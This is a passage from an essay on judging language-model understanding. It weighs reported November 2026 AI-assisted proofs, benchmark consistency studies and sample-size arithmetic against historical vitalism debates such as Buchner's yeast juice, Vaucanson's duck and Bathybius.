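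The skeptic's reply is strongest when it includes a prediction like this one. Buchner could test his critics' claim that his yeast juice contained living fragments. Similarly, someone who says that a network has no real map should expect it to fail when a road is closed. A skeptic who never says what the right mechanism would do differently is in much the same position as the later defenders of entelechy.

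The standard also has to be one that people can meet. Many of us would draw a poor map of a city we get around easily, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that people also memorize the table for adding single digits. But we can usually find another way when a road is closed, so finding a detour is a fairer test than drawing a map.

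## How to judge competence from performance

Closing roads was a good test of the Manhattan network because the researchers had a full map of the streets and could check every route. Nobody has a comparable map for a general language model, so we have to use particular successes and failures to infer its *competence*, meaning what it can reliably do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. A single success shows that a system can do something at least once, and a single failure shows that it can't always do it. There were striking examples of both from the leading models in November 2026.

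### Proofs that nobody had written

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed where the zeros of a certain function lie. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. His guess, the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

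Code can pass such a check and still prove the wrong statement, so volunteers checked four things, described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

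Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. To calculate the determinant of a square grid of numbers, we multiply certain entries together, then add some of the products and subtract others. For the permanent, we add them all. The determinant can be calculated efficiently, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent can't be if we may only add and multiply. Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, leaving out a constant, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n.

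OpenAI had already released a proof in September that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the announcement set off a heated dispute about how much people and AI had each contributed.

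No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because nobody had written them. That rules out at least the simple form of the LOOK-UP explanation of success. The models probably combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too.

The results also bear on whether language models are "stochastic parrots". Aaronson (2026) used the phrase sarcastically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and added a note saying so after readers complained that he was insulting the models. The original description claimed that language models stitch words together haphazardly and without reference to meaning. The first part can't be true of these proofs, because Lean only checks proofs, and haphazard stitching would not produce a valid one in the lifetime of the universe. The second part is about what the symbols refer to, and a Lean certificate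 is no evidence on that either way.

We also need to know how people chose the problems. If a company tries a thousand open problems and announces the ten that its model solved, those ten may have been easier for AI than anyone realized. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that this explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis. For decades people had named it in advance as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable.

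But frequent failure matters less in mathematics than in most fields. If a model makes a thousand bad attempts and one good one, a proof checker can identify the good one, which is as valid as if it had come first. These proofs therefore show what the models can do at their best, but very little about how often they make mistakes.

### What skeptics said models could not do

Skeptics have sometimes said in advance what would show them to be wrong, and we can check how those predictions have done.

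Language models now pass Bender and Koller's bear test from 2020. A prediction that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in January 2022 has also proved wrong. He said that a model trained on text alone, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down. By 2023, chatbots trained on text were answering such questions correctly. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text states, when it can also combine things that many texts imply.

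Later in 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
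- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A prediction about 2029 can't be confirmed before then, though it can be refuted. The last prediction is the closest to being refuted, since Alpöge and Claude formalized in Lean an argument that runs to more than 250,000 pages when written out. That doesn't quite refute it, because the argument was their own and Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs". The prediction about the cook still stands. Whether the other three have been refuted depends largely on how strictly we read "accurately" and "reliably", and a model that usually succeeds would not clearly refute Marcus.

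Jaeger claimed in 2023 that algorithms can't find new ways to represent a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the November proofs. He could reply that people found the new representations. Marcus (2026) makes a similar point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months.

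This claim holds for the Riemann hypothesis until someone repeats the work without a guide, but it doesn't extend to AI mathematics in general. In October, OpenAI had released hundreds of solutions to open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

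Like skeptics, forecasters misjudged the pace. According to Yudkowsky, they were still predicting 2035 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a week before one appeared.

### Good definitions, bad examples

Performance skeptics also have evidence. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered no when asked whether the word rhymed.

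Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question what exams show. We can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write incorrect haiku. A small set of questions, which they call a *keystone*, can therefore be enough to identify the people who understand the concept, because nobody else would answer them all correctly. But if a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

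To find out how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it use the concept in three ways. Models failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time at editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether a given example fit. The researchers report this last rate as 0.55 because guessing would get half of these questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing.

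They also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to classify it as one or the other. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme would do well on this test, so GPT-4o's score suggests it had no settled idea.

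The general argument about exams seems right and doesn't depend on these particular numbers, which are less convincing. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples and did not give the tasks to a comparison group. Some tasks were hard. In one, models had to find psychological biases in Reddit posts, and hired experts decided the right answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a stranger on Reddit had committed it. Most teachers have also met students who can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers partly answer this last point by adding several correct classifications to the keystone, which made a model's later answers only a little more reliable.

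The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument about exams still applies to the newer models. If a model's mistakes don't follow the human pattern, both a high score and a stupid mistake may show less about its competence than they would about a person's. An adult who can't count the mugs on a table probably has something seriously wrong with them, but we can't infer the same about a model that fails at this.

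### One try or sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study of such mistakes. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

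The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on the study's main measure, which requires consistency.

There is a tempting explanation for these two numbers. Suppose that a model has a 3% chance of slipping on every try, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it gets through five tries without a slip is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

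That is exactly the average, but the match is a coincidence, because the study's measure uses sixteen tries rather than five. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, and 0.97¹⁶ is only about 0.61. The leading models did far better than that, so their mistakes can't be independent slips.

A model might instead fail on the same things every time. The table compares three imaginary models that all get 97% on a single try. The first makes mistakes at random. The second always fails the same 3% of questions, which are scattered among the families. The third lacks 3% of the skills, so it fails every question in the families that test them.

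| Kind of failure | Right five times in a row on one question | Right on all sixteen tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 86% | 61% |
| The same scattered questions | 97% | 89% |
| Whole skills missing | 97% | 97% |

The real average of 86% is closest to the second row. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that row especially well. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it hardly ever slipped at random. Weaker models slipped more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 84% right at least once but only 53% right all four times. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the main measure came from questions that a model got wrong in every run, and half from questions that it got right in only some runs.

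If a model's mistakes are random slips, we can ask it several times and take the most common answer. But if it always miscounts a particular bunch of overlapping keys, asking again produces the same wrong number.

Such fixed failures often seem to come from some detail of a particular picture rather than a gap in ability. A model that couldn't count overlapping objects should fail several questions in the family that tests this. But in most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed only one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and mostly got the rest right.

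Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability, since they solved nearly every family of questions at least once. This standard is too generous, because a model can meet it by getting one answer right in sixteen tries, possibly on the easiest of the four questions in a family. We would not say that someone can parallel park if they managed it once in sixteen attempts, in the biggest space.

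Whether a failure is evidence against understanding also depends on its cause. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning hardly helped with these. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more room to reason raised its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A person with blurred eyesight can miscount mugs and still understand counting, and many of these failures may be similar. About 8% of the wrong answers seem to be stronger evidence against understanding. In these, the model either gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle when a crucial detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise. Skeptics who argue from performance have criticized this sort of shortcut since BERT.

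These percentages don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had got it wrong, and they also looked for questions where failure would be shocking. Four people tried the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools, and they answered 91% of the questions that survived the selection correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer sixteen such questions without a mistake only about one time in five, but nobody would conclude from this that people don't understand everyday objects such as mugs.

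### How many questions are enough

Someone who wants to know how often a model is right needs questions chosen at random, not for their difficulty. The mathematician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality in 1963 that tells us how many. If a model answers n questions drawn independently from some collection, then

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

where the error is the difference between its score on the sample and its true accuracy on the whole collection, and t is the largest error we are willing to accept. Suppose we want to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Then t is 0.05 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

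n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

So 738 questions are enough, whether the collection contains ten thousand or infinitely many. This guarantee holds for any true accuracy, so fewer questions would be enough for a model that is nearly always right.

But the result covers only the collection we drew from. If we draw 738 questions from last year's tax returns, we learn how the model does on those returns. We can't be sure how it will do on next year's, after the law has changed, because those questions had no chance of being in the sample. Similarly, testing the Manhattan network on any number of further ordinary trips would have confirmed its 99% without revealing how badly it handled detours.

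Checking that very bad answers are rare takes many more questions than measuring an average score. According to *Understanding Understanding*, a system understands a subject only if it scores well on average and almost never gives a ridiculous answer. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 2,000 is ridiculous, we would have to ask about 6,000 questions and get no ridiculous answers. If we got even one, we would have to ask more. The paper suggests 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers, and estimates that having people judge that many would cost over $100,000 each time. It found in 2024 that, by this standard, language models did not understand any subject of much size. We would have to run the test to know whether this is still true.

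A score also depends on the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions for AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on those 99, and a larger sample would not fix this. Lean proofs avoid the problem because the checker needs no answer key.

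### Five steps and one proof

Chen and colleagues offer a guide for assessing any claim that a machine understands something:

1. Say which system the claim is about.
2. Say what it is supposed to understand.
3. Say what notion of understanding is in use, including any requirement about history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the claim.
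5. Decide whether the system understands the target.

We can try this on a claim that the news of November 2026 invites, that Claude understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

*The system* could be Claude alone, Claude with Lean to check its work, or Claude, Lean and Alpöge together. Marcus complains that many people on social media credited AI alone. Alpöge chose the approach and tested it with Claude in a simpler setting, and Claude then did much of the technical work in areas of number theory that he did not know well. The proof is therefore an achievement of all three, which Chen and colleagues would call a distributed system.

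The claim is about understanding this proof, which is different from understanding number theory or understanding why the hypothesis is true.

An ability-based account of understanding is the natural choice, since nobody seems to have published a study of what happens inside the model when it works on this proof. Someone who understands a proof can not only produce it but also identify its key steps, shorten it, and predict what would fail without a certain assumption. We can leave conscious experience aside, though some people would not.

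The Lean certificate shows that the proof is correct, but not that anyone, human or machine, can do the other things on that list. The written version is 250,000 pages long, which gives some reason for doubt, because people who understand an argument well can usually state it more briefly. But it is hard to see how Claude could have worked through such an argument without any grasp of how the parts fit together.

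De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. If they are right about the word "proof", we may need another word for what Alpöge released. But their argument is about whether mathematicians understand the result. It doesn't show that the AI failed to understand it, since a student can understand a subject and still write an essay that baffles its readers.

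The evidence supports the claim that Alpöge, Claude and Lean together had enough command of the relevant number theory to find a correct proof, but not yet the claim that Claude alone understands it. Mathematicians could test the second claim fairly easily by asking Claude, without Alpöge's help, for the main idea in ten pages, or by changing an assumption and asking where the argument breaks. OpenAI's results from single prompts are better evidence of what a model can do without guidance, though we would need to go through the same steps for each of them.

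### Reliability without an answer to Searle

We can measure how reliable a machine is without settling whether machines can understand in principle. Searle and his critics could agree on a model's score on the 738 questions, because they disagree about what the score is evidence of. In the same way, brewers knew which yeast to trust long before Buchner found out how fermentation works.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort letters from patients by urgency. It can draw letters at random, have nurses sort them too, and count how often the model puts an urgent letter in the wrong pile. It can also submit each letter several times to see whether the model's mistakes are random or consistent. Proving that the model did or didn't understand the letters would not change the count. Nurses understand the letters and still make mistakes, so the hospital would have to worry about the letters the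 model got wrong even if it understood every word.

The two questions are related because the hospital will one day receive letters unlike any in its sample, perhaps during an epidemic of a new disease. The test results don't show how the model will handle those letters. Researchers could make a reasonable prediction if they knew how the model picks out urgent letters, for example whether it relies on the symptoms described or just reacts to words like "severe". This is a good practical reason to care about understanding in the model-based sense. The hospital can investigate that kind of understanding without deciding whether the model has experiences or whether its words refer to anything.

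## Which parts of the history carry over

Anyone who cites the defeat of vitalism as evidence against skeptics of language model understanding is arguing by analogy. The strength of that argument depends on which features the skeptics share with the vitalists. Testing a model, as a hospital might, doesn't require any opinion about vitalists.

### How to test an analogy

In the simplest argument from analogy, two things are alike in several ways and the first has some further feature, so the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures. His reasons were that they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the earth does, and that several have moons.

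Irrelevant likenesses don't strengthen an analogy, though textbooks often say that more likenesses make it stronger. For example, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this likeness that lines of the same length do too.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed listing the features of the two cases in parallel columns, then looking down each column as well as across. She required the similarities to have some causal connection with the feature being inferred. Reid's argument is therefore weak unless similarities such as having a moon help to make a planet habitable. She also required that the second case not lack anything essential to how the first one worked.

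Paul Bartha's 2010 version is a little looser. The connection must be clear but need not be causal, and there must be no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the second case. Requiring a causal connection does seem too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction.

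Hesse's and Bartha's conditions are easy to apply to vitalism, though neither set was meant for it in particular. The vitalists go in one column, the skeptics go in the other, and the further feature is being wrong. The vitalists' conclusion was false because of how organisms work. Their reasoning didn't make it false, since bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, but it does explain how careful people became so sure of it. If skeptics reason in the same way, their certainty should impress us less, but whether language models understand anything still depends on the models.

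### Likenesses in the reasoning

The similarity people mention most between vitalism and doubt about language models is the argument from the lack of a known mechanism. Donohue and Wolfe quote two philosophers who objected when vitalists argued this way. Philipp Frank found Driesch's case "not entirely convincing" because there might be an undiscovered combination of inorganic elements. Morris Cohen said that nobody had a logical proof that physics and chemistry would never explain life.

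Their objection also applies to a skeptic who says predicting text can't teach a system about causes because nobody can see how it would. But many skeptics argue almost the reverse. Vitalists were certain of the effect, such as a half embryo becoming a whole larva, and could not find a mechanism for it. A skeptic who says that a language model "only multiplies numbers" is certain of the mechanism and denies the effect. That argument may be bad, but we can't reject it by pointing out that mechanisms are sometimes found later.

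Skeptics also resemble vitalists when they give up each criterion for understanding once machines meet it. Chess and Go were once tests of machine understanding. Skeptics may now be giving up the Turing test too. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes some people who think that language models have passed it but are still not intelligent, others who take passing as a sign of intelligence, and others who deny that any model has passed.

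Changing a criterion can be right, though. Stéphane Leduc, a French physician and committed mechanist, went through the supposed marks of life one at a time in *The Mechanism of Life* (Leduc, 1911). People once thought that whatever moved was alive, including streams and the wind. Some physiologists proposed responsiveness, but everything responds to something, if only by expanding when heated. A professor of physiology taught that life is marked by effects out of proportion to their causes, because a one-gram weight falling on a nerve can make a muscle lift ten grams. Leduc answered that a match can blow up a powder factory. He also argued that feeding is not unique to living things, since a lump of calcium chloride in a solution of sodium carbonate takes in one substance and expels another.

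Each time, giving up the criterion was more sensible than deciding that powder factories are alive. Likewise, people who thought chess required understanding could learn from chess programs that it doesn't, because searching through enormous numbers of moves also works. A new criterion is suspicious if its only merit is that machines can't meet it yet. But if a skeptic can explain what it has to do with understanding, adopting it may be progress.

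Leduc drew a much bolder conclusion. Since we can't define the exact boundary between life and everything else, he wrote, "we may fairly conclude that no such separation exists". This doesn't follow, because noon is different from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. He had also tested each criterion for life on a different object. Streams move and crystals grow, but a mouse does both and a great deal more. Skeptics about machine understanding could raise a similar objection when one program played chess and another translated French. That objection is much weaker now that a single model can translate, write software and help to prove theorems.

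The last similarity is that both views can assume something no test can detect. Some skeptics would deny that a model understands even if it passed every test and had all the right internal workings, much as a vitalist could say that entelechy is present whenever a gene becomes active. Biologists dropped entelechy because it explained nothing, and that is an equally good reason to drop an undetectable ingredient in understanding if skeptics introduced it to explain what people can do. But that reason doesn't apply to experience, which we know about from our own case and did not introduce to explain anything.

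### Explaining life and recognizing it

Driesch and his opponents agreed that sea urchins are alive and were trying to explain what makes them so. The dispute over language models is about whether a new kind of thing understands at all. We could have a complete explanation of human understanding and still not know whether it applies to a model, just as we could know exactly how birds fly and still have to find out whether a particular machine can.

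The two debates have a critical difference, in Bartha's sense. Everyone could already see that embryos regulate themselves, and biologists showed that a mechanism was enough for this. Showing that a mechanism is enough for what a language model does would not answer skeptics, because they already accept that and deny that what the model does is understanding.

Buchner's yeast juice is a better precedent for defenders of the models. People had not agreed beforehand that a liquid without cells could ferment sugar, and he showed that it could. But his critics accepted that turning sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide in that way is fermentation. If people agreed as much on what understanding consists of, we could settle by experiment whether the models understand.

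Many skeptics also accept that human understanding is wholly physical. Jaeger (2023) bases the case against machine understanding on how organisms are organized. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, also gives physical reasons for doubting that AI is conscious. One is that an algorithm is still the same algorithm if a million years pass between two steps, while a living thing has to work continuously against its decay. This is a physical difference that doesn't depend on a vital force, though it may not matter for understanding, since a proof is no worse for taking a long time.

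These skeptics reject the central claim of vitalism, that physics and chemistry are not enough. They could still be making a similar mistake on a smaller scale if they conclude that no computation could understand because no computation they know of does. But we would have to find that mistake in their arguments rather than infer it from their skepticism.

### Learning from human text

The evidence also differs. If a crow drops stones into a tube of water to bring food within reach, nobody suspects it of copying a description of a clever crow. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may sound as if they understand something only because people who understood it wrote the text they learned from.

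Seth compares language models with AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is rather similar to a language model inside, but he has never heard anyone claim that it is conscious. He thinks that language, which people regard as distinctively human, leads us to see other human qualities in language models, including understanding. He doesn't show that we are wrong to see them, but we should give less weight to the impression.

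A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less. The rule for updating on evidence is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | understands) / P(evidence | does not understand)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model understands a certain proof, so the odds are 1. It then writes, "Now I see where my argument went wrong." People often write this, so a model might do so with a probability of 0.9 if it understands and 0.8 if it doesn't. The odds rise to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, or a probability of about 53%, so we have learned almost nothing about whether it understands the proof.

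Suppose that the model actually repairs the argument, in a way that nobody had published. The probability of this might be 0.5 if it understands and 0.01 if it doesn't. Even odds that it understands would then rise to 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. So models' learning from people is a reason to discount their manner much more than their results, as long as the results are new and we can check them. It does little to support skepticism about the mathematics of November 2026.

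### A duck, some slime and a chemical garden

If the dispute is about whether a new thing has a familiar property, the closest precedents are cases where people asked whether something was alive or did what living things do. Mechanists got some of these cases wrong.

In 1739 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck of gilded copper. It flapped its wings, ate grain from a spectator's hand and, after a pause, excreted. Vaucanson said it dissolved the food inside. The historian Jessica Riskin told Stanford University that audiences knew the duck wasn't really alive, though they thought someone might one day make an artificial creature. Many did believe that it digested food. In 1783 an observer noticed that the grain stopped at the bottom of the mouth tube, and that the pause was too short for digestion. Someone had loaded fake droppings into the other end before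 the show.

The duck had the right input and the right output, but nothing connected them. A spectator could have found this out by feeding it blue grain and checking the color of what came out. Whether the spectator believed in a vital force had no bearing on whether to trust the duck. Othello-GPT passed a similar test when researchers altered its record of one square and its predicted moves changed to match.

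The second case fooled some of the best biologists of the nineteenth century. In 1868 Thomas Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, examined mud from the bottom of the North Atlantic that had been stored in alcohol for ten years. He saw a transparent jelly and took it for protoplasm, the living substance inside cells. He named the new organism *Bathybius haeckelii*, after the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel.

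Haeckel had been hoping for something like *Bathybius*. Dolan (2020) recounts in *The famous and lesser-known illustrations of Thomas Huxley's Bathybius* that Haeckel told Darwin in 1865 about another formless creature and suggested that such a thing might arise from non-living matter. This would have helped with a gap in the theory of evolution, which did not explain how life began. Huxley drew *Bathybius* in three small, crude sketches. Haeckel drew something more like an amoeba, and a popular book of 1873 set his figure against a black background, which made it look solid. Dolan suspects that people believed in *Bathybius* partly because the pictures were so good.

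The survey ship HMS *Challenger* then spent about three years looking for it and found none in fresh mud. According to the science writer Corfield, the ship's chemist, John Young Buchanan, evaporated water from the sea bottom and found no sign of the organic matter that so much living jelly should have left. His colleague John Murray followed the original instructions for preserving samples and got plenty of the jelly, which matched the published description except that it didn't move. Buchanan found that it was calcium sulphate, which alcohol precipitates from seawater. When he dissolved it and let the water evaporate, it formed gypsum crystals.

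*Bathybius* had passed the usual tests. The precipitate took up carmine, a dye biologists used to stain living material, and a letter from the ship described it as "in every way comporting itself like an organic thing". Huxley published the news in *Notes from the "Challenger"* in August 1875 and took responsibility for what was probably his mistake. He later joked to the British Association (*Report to BAAS*) that his young friend *Bathybius* had "not altogether verified the promise of his youth". Haeckel kept *Bathybius* in his textbook until at least 1879.

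Huxley and Haeckel were right that living things are physical, but this general view made their mistake about this jelly easier to make, because it led them to expect something halfway between chemicals and cells. People discovered the error when they prepared the sample differently. Similarly, BERT's skill at following arguments disappeared when researchers altered the test so that words like "not" no longer gave away the answer.

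Leduc's own experiments are the third and most instructive case. He placed crystals of metal salts in a solution of sodium silicate. As *Stéphane Leduc and the vital exception in the Life Sciences* (Clément, 2015) explains, a thin membrane forms around the crystal, and water passes in through it until the pressure breaks it. Some of the salt escapes, reacts with the solution and forms a new membrane a little further out. As this repeats, the crystal slowly grows into something that can look like a plant, a fungus or a shell.

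Besides looking alive, the growths fed and grew, according to Leduc, and his English translator added that they could repair injuries and reproduce crudely by budding. The translator wrote that they imitated organisms "so closely as to deceive the very elect". But in 1938 the biochemist Alexander Oparin called the likeness "as superficial as that between a person and his marble image".

The resemblance between Leduc's growths and plants was poor evidence that they had similar causes. In Hesse's columns, a branching plant and a branching growth are very alike when read across, but their causes, read down, are different. A plant branches because its cells divide and respond to one another, using genes that it can pass on with variations, and nothing like this happens in Leduc's jars.

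Bensaude-Vincent (2009), in *Biomimetic Chemistry and Synthetic Biology*, agrees that "analogy is not identity", and that the growths gave Leduc no good reason to believe in spontaneous generation. But she doubts he mistook them for real organisms. He used them to study how physical forces produce shapes, as biologists use mice to study human disease. Clément thinks he was ahead of his time, since biologists who study embryos now pay much more attention to physical forces. A language model could similarly help researchers study how people process sentences, whether or not the model understands language.

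### Choosing the precedents

When people compare skeptics to vitalists, they choose a precedent in which the doubters lost. A skeptic could just as easily choose *Bathybius* and reach the opposite conclusion. The table lists precedents of both kinds.

| What people doubted | Were they right? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| That chemists could make organic compounds | No | Wöhler, Kolbe and others made them |
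| That sugar could ferment without living cells | No | Buchner's yeast juice fermented it |
| That any mechanism could make a whole larva from part of an embryo | No | Biologists found out how cells can respond to their position |
| That Vaucanson's duck digested grain | Yes | The grain never left the mouth tube |
| That *Bathybius* was alive | Yes | It was calcium sulphate |
| That Leduc's growths were alive | Yes | They had no cells or genes |
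| That microbes could arise in boiled broth | Yes | Pasteur's broth stayed clear if he kept dust out |

This is not a random sample either, so we can't use the count of four to three to estimate how often doubters are right. But it does correct a false impression left by the word "vitalist", which has become a name for people who lost an argument. The people who rightly doubted *Bathybius* have no such name, so nobody compares skeptics to them. Donohue and Wolfe warn against writing the history of vitalism as a "victors' narrative", and choosing vitalism as the precedent introduces a similar bias.

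In this table, the doubters who were wrong had said that something could not happen at all without life or some special vital factor, while those who were right had mostly doubted one particular object or process. Claims that something is impossible can also be right, as with perpetual motion, but they need much stronger support.

Pasteur was right in one of his doubts about life and wrong in another. *Historical paradigm shifts in defining life* (2025), a review, notes that for much of recorded history people accepted Aristotle's doctrine that living things can arise spontaneously. Pasteur helped to end that belief, and he was right that the broth in his flasks didn't produce life on its own. But he was wrong to doubt that sugar could ferment without living organisms. His flask experiments also didn't show that life could never come from lifeless chemicals, and most biologists now think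 that it did so at least once, on the early earth. In 1860, nobody could have worked out which of his doubts were right just from knowing that he was a doubter, or even that he was an excellent chemist.

### Is "understanding" a vital force too?

Skeptics can reply that attributing understanding to a model may itself resemble vitalism. Saying that a model solved a physics problem because it understands physics sounds a lot like saying that an embryo healed because of its entelechy. Leduc complained that when Aristotle explained life by entelechy, he "only substitutes one unknown epithet for another". If our only evidence that the model understands physics is that it solved the problem, we have done the same.

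One reply, from Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models*, starts from the claim that we attribute understanding to other people because it is useful. We can't observe understanding, but attributing it lets us predict what people will do without knowing what is going on in their brains. If we think a colleague understands spreadsheets, we expect her to be able to repair a formula she has never seen. Van Dijk and colleagues then ask when it would make sense to attribute understanding to language models.

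On this view, the explanation has content if it leads us to expect something we would not otherwise expect. Suppose a model correctly calculates the interest on a loan. If it has memorized similar examples, it may fail when the interest is paid at unusual intervals. If it understands compound interest, it should handle those intervals, work backwards from the final sum to the rate, and notice when we slip a mistake into the calculation. We can test all three. The Manhattan network gave excellent directions but failed a similar test when it met detours. Unlike Driesch's entelechy, the hypothesis that the network understood Manhattan could be tested, and it turned out to be false.

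A weakness of the reply is that these predictions rely on abilities occurring together as they usually do in people. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually complete a simple poem in it, but GPT-4o explained one correctly and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. If we say a model understands poetry and expect everything we would expect of a person, we will sometimes be wrong. We therefore have to specify the predictions we are making, which we rarely need to do for people.

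People who say language models understand can also make the word "understand" meaningless by how they explain failures. When an embryo failed to form a whole organism, Driesch blamed its material. Someone who credits every success to understanding and blames every failure on a badly worded question protects the claim from disproof in the same way. Badly worded questions do cause failures, so the excuse may be true, but it is not very convincing unless the person says beforehand what a well-worded question looks like and accepts the result when somebody asks one.

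An explanation can also start out nearly empty and improve. In 1897 "zymase" was little more than a name for whatever in yeast juice fermented sugar. The name became more informative as Harden and Young began to separate the juice's ingredients. Interpretability researchers have similarly begun to identify the parts of a few abilities, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Anyone who dislikes the word "understands" can instead describe how the model combines a rough estimate with a memorized table of last digits.
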